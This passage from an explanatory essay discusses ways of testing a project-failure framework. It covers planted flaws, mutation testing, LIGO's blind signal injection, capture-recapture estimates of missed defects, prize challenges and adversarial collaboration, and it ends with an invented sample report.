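Finally, people other than the author should judge the results, and it helps to split the job in two. One person reads the files from a project's first six months and records which signs it showed. Another reads the final accounts and decides how it ended. The first reader can't use hindsight to conclude that a sponsor had lost interest, and the second can't interpret the ending to fit a prediction they haven't seen.

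These measures make it harder to hide a case that breaks the framework, but they do little about what the consultant overlooks. If all 60 files come from software projects, so do the 20 in the locked drawer. To find out how much their tests miss, the consultant needs to look for flaws that someone else already knows about.

### Planting flaws on purpose

In *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) credit Harlan Mills of IBM with introducing this idea to software in 1972. Mills proposed adding known errors to a program before testing it. The share of these errors that the testers find is an estimate of their detection rate.

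Suppose a colleague plants 20 flaws in copies of the five signs, one per copy, and the consultant finds six. The estimated detection rate is 6/20, or 30%. If the real framework has one flaw that is about as hard to find, then

likelihood ratio = 1 / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 1.4,

and a client who started at 10% confidence should end at about 14%.

This estimate is rough because it is based on only 20 flaws. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 12% to 54%, which gives likelihood ratios between 1.1 and 2.2. Even a ratio of 2.2 would raise the client's confidence to only about 20%.

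The consultant wrote the original, so they would notice a changed sentence without testing anything. The colleague should therefore reword every copy and plant flaws that only a test can reveal. For example, the colleague could replace one sign with another that, according to records the consultant hasn't seen, is just as common in successful projects. A few extra copies should have no planted flaw. Otherwise, the consultant could get a perfect score by objecting to every copy.

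A rate of 30% wouldn't be unusually bad. *BMJ* researchers added nine major errors to each of three medical papers and sent them to over 600 of the journal's reviewers. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, the reviewers found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine, depending on the paper.

Programmers have automated the method as mutation testing. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as a minus sign in place of a plus or a missing line. Programmers run their existing tests on every copy and count how many of the changes the tests catch. Some changes don't affect what the program does, and programmers try to leave these out of the count. The consultant's colleague should do the same. If five of the 20 planted flaws turned out to be harmless rewordings, the consultant would have found six out of 15, or 40%.

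*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Harper, Gulati and Ritchey, 2025) describes a system that plants faults related to a particular concern, such as privacy, keeps those that the existing tests miss, and writes new tests that catch them. Meta applied it to 10,795 sections of code and got 571 new tests. In trials at Messenger and WhatsApp, engineers accepted 73% of the system's tests, although they judged only 36% relevant to privacy.

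The consultant can learn from the 14 missed flaws in the same way. If most of them concerned staffing, the next challenges should too. The colleague would then have to plant new flaws to measure the improved detection rate.

### LIGO's sealed envelope

LIGO is a pair of American observatories built to detect gravitational waves, which are tiny distortions of space-time. In 2010 nobody had yet detected one directly. The analysts at LIGO and its European partner, Virgo, had agreed that a few colleagues could secretly add fake signals to the data. These colleagues would record what they had added, if anything, in a sealed envelope.

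On 16 September 2010 a strong but fake signal appeared that looked like two black holes or neutron stars merging. As LIGO describes it, the teams calculated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years. They wrote a paper on the discovery, an independent committee checked the work, and the scientists voted unanimously that it was ready to announce. They learned that the signal was fake on 14 March 2011, when they opened the envelope that held the answer with 300 people in the room.

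The analysts hadn't known whether the signal was real or fake. LIGO (2017) called this the genius of the scheme, because it gave people a reason to doubt whatever they already believed, whether they dreamed of a Nobel prize or were tempted to dismiss the signal and go to bed. The uncertainty was also hard on them, and one of the scientists recalled in Nautilus that they swung daily between exhilaration and exhaustion.

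The fake signal tested the judging and the reporting as well as the search. It also exposed a mistake by the people who planted it. They meant to imitate a neutron star merging with a black hole, but two bugs in their old software made the signal look like two black holes in the wrong part of the sky. Whoever plants flaws in the five signs should have somebody check those flaws first.

But finding one strong signal doesn't show how many faint ones the analysts would have missed. An author needs to plant many flaws, some harder to find than others, to estimate how often the tests catch them.

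### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

The consultant's 30% applies to real flaws only if they are about as hard to find as the planted ones. Briand and colleagues mention an objection by the engineer John Musa and his co-authors, who thought planted software errors are much easier to find than real ones.

Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, found strong evidence that planted bugs can be easier to find than real ones. They ran eight fuzzers for over 80 years of computer time on programs with planted bugs. The fuzzers found most of the planted bugs but none of the 50 real bugs already reported in the same programs. This was partly because all 17 real bugs in one program needed start-up options that the experiment didn't use. But the planted bugs were also easier to reach. In the three programs with known real bugs, 85% of the planted ones were at most one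 step away from code that the fuzzers typically reached within an hour.

Years of earlier testing had probably removed the real bugs that were easy to find from at least one of these programs. The same may be true of the five signs, because the consultant will have fixed the obvious flaws while writing the framework. The flaws that remain are probably harder to find than ones a colleague adds in an afternoon.

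Planted flaws can also be too hard to find. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, studied a European Space Agency program with 38 known real faults. Typical sets of 100 tests caught 76% of the real faults and 75% of the mutants. In seven smaller programs, where people had planted faults by hand, the average detection rate was 22 percentage points lower for those faults than for the mutants. The people who prepared the smaller programs had thrown out any fault that too many tests caught.

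The close match between mutants and real faults was found in a single program. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) cites later research that found only a weak link between catching mutants and catching real faults, once the researchers accounted for the number of tests.

The colleague's choice of flaws also affects the rate. Most of the AI reviewers that Zubeldia and colleagues tested caught blatant errors more often than subtle ones. The colleague should therefore sort the flaws by difficulty beforehand and report a separate rate for each group. Better still, some of the flaws could be mistakes that other consultants made in similar frameworks.

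If the consultant is half as likely to find a real flaw as a planted one, the detection rate is 15% and the likelihood ratio is about 1.2. If the consultant is twice as likely, the figures are 60% and 2.5. The client's final probability would then be between 12% and 22%.

### Estimating what two testers both missed

Two people who test a framework separately can estimate how many flaws they both missed, without having to plant any. Biologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch some more. If few animals in the second catch have marks, the population is probably large.

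Suppose the consultant finds 10 flaws in a draft of the framework and a colleague finds 8, and 4 of these are the same. The colleague found 4 of the consultant's 10, or 40%. If the colleague also found 40% of all the flaws, then 8 is 40% of the total, so

estimated total = (10 × 8) / 4 = 20.

Between them they found 10 + 8 − 4 = 14 flaws, which leaves about six.

This assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that the draft has 10 easy flaws, each of which a tester has an 80% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, each with a 10% chance. On average, each tester finds 10 flaws, and about 6.6 of these are found by both. The formula then gives a total of about 15. The testers will think about two flaws remain, when there are nearly 17.

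Shared blind spots have the same effect. If the draft has another ten flaws that appear only in railway cases, and both testers have always worked in software, neither will find any of them and the estimate will still be 20.

AI reviewers can all miss the same errors too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. For the seven they all missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Omissions may be easy to miss in a framework as well. The five signs don't mention railways, for example, so a reader has no claim about railways to object to.

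Briand and colleagues tested capture-recapture estimates of how many defects a document contains. They used inspections that software professionals at NASA had made of requirements documents with known defects. The estimates were usually too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the best versions allowed for some defects being harder to find than others, and were typically off by 5% to 16%.

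Two testers should therefore usually treat their estimate as a minimum. It can be too high if they divide up the work, with one checking budgets and the other sponsors, because they will then find too few of the same flaws. If neither finds any flaws, the formula gives 0/0, and they need planted flaws instead.

### Offering a prize

An author can try to attract critics by offering a prize for breaking the framework. Schneier thinks an unclaimed prize shows almost nothing. In the mid-1980s the designers of a cipher called FEAL published an encrypted message and offered a prize to the first person to read it. Nobody won, although cryptographers later broke FEAL in several ways. The contest gave contestants only the encrypted message, but cryptographers normally assume an attacker knows everything except the secret key.

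The organiser of a prize contest also doesn't know who took part. Ten people who each spent 100 hours may all have tried the same thing, or may not have been competent. And prizes pay experts badly. In 1998 Schneier put a competent cryptanalyst's time at $125 an hour, so a $10,000 prize would pay for two weeks. But an expert with a one in ten chance of winning can expect only $1,000 on average, enough for one day.

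Schneier offered $10,000 for the best criticism of his own cipher, Twofish. He published the whole design, and entrants could win without completely breaking the cipher. The consultant could similarly share the project records, pay for the best criticism of the five signs, and let an outsider pick the winner.

Even so, if there is only a 10% chance that a competent critic looks at the framework, and such a critic would find any flaw half the time, an unclaimed prize has a likelihood ratio of about 1.05. The consultant would probably do better to pay the railway manager instead, who earns the fee whether or not the five signs fail.

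### Working with an opponent

A critic with a rival theory has a reason to work hard even without a prize. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together to test their competing predictions. The consultant could work with a rival who thinks that large projects fail because of untried technology. They would look for projects for which their theories predict different outcomes, such as one with a changing budget, a bored sponsor and thoroughly familiar software. The rival would also suggest cases that the consultant would never think of.

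Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. Most said the work was harder than usual, but most also thought the result was better than their other research, and nobody thought it was worse. Serious conflicts were rare, and 27 of the 29 said they would do it again, nine of them with reservations.

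The scholars recommended a written agreement at the start, preregistration and a neutral arbiter. In one project, everybody agreed beforehand to publish no matter which model the data supported. One arbiter analysed the data without knowing which data came from which experimental condition.

Only about 34% of respondents reported a change of belief, while 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Nobody said the results favoured their opponent. Isch and colleagues suggest that many theories are right in some circumstances and wrong in others, but also that people may still have been defending their own side. Scholars whose theories did badly may also have been less willing to answer. No one who had abandoned a collaboration took part, so the survey probably makes the method look better than it is.

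If the consultant and the rival publish their predictions alongside the results, the client can see whose were right, even if neither side admits being wrong.

### A report to replace "40 out of 40"

With these measures, the consultant could publish a report like the invented one below. It lists seven breaks, so the framework is flawed, though it may still be useful.

> I designed the five signs to identify large projects that will finish more than 10% over their original budget or schedule, and I earn money from them. On 2 March, before seeing any results, I gave a colleague a written rule under which a project would count against the framework if it showed at least four signs in its first six months and still finished within both limits. I committed to testing 40 projects and to making no repairs until I had finished. An outsider read the early files of every large project in three clients'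 archives and found 160 with at least four signs, and my colleague picked 40 of these at random. A second outsider, who didn't know my predictions, used the final accounts to decide how each project had ended. Thirty-three exceeded at least one limit, so the framework was wrong about seven. The 95% confidence interval for its error rate on projects like these is 7% to 33%. If the signs were worthless, I would expect an error rate of about 50%, because about half of all the large projects in the archives finished within both limits. All 40 were software projects at private companies. I haven't tested the signs on railways, buildings or government projects, and I don't know how many projects exceed a limit without showing them. My colleague also planted 20 flaws in reworded copies of the framework, and I found only six, so I may well have missed flaws in the original. These are the only challenges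 I have run since 2 March. Before that I ran 40 that I chose myself. Thirty of them were famous failures, and I wrongly counted a successful hospital as a failure because its car park opened late. I have since added a condition about staffing, which nobody has tested. I will send the full log to anyone who asks.
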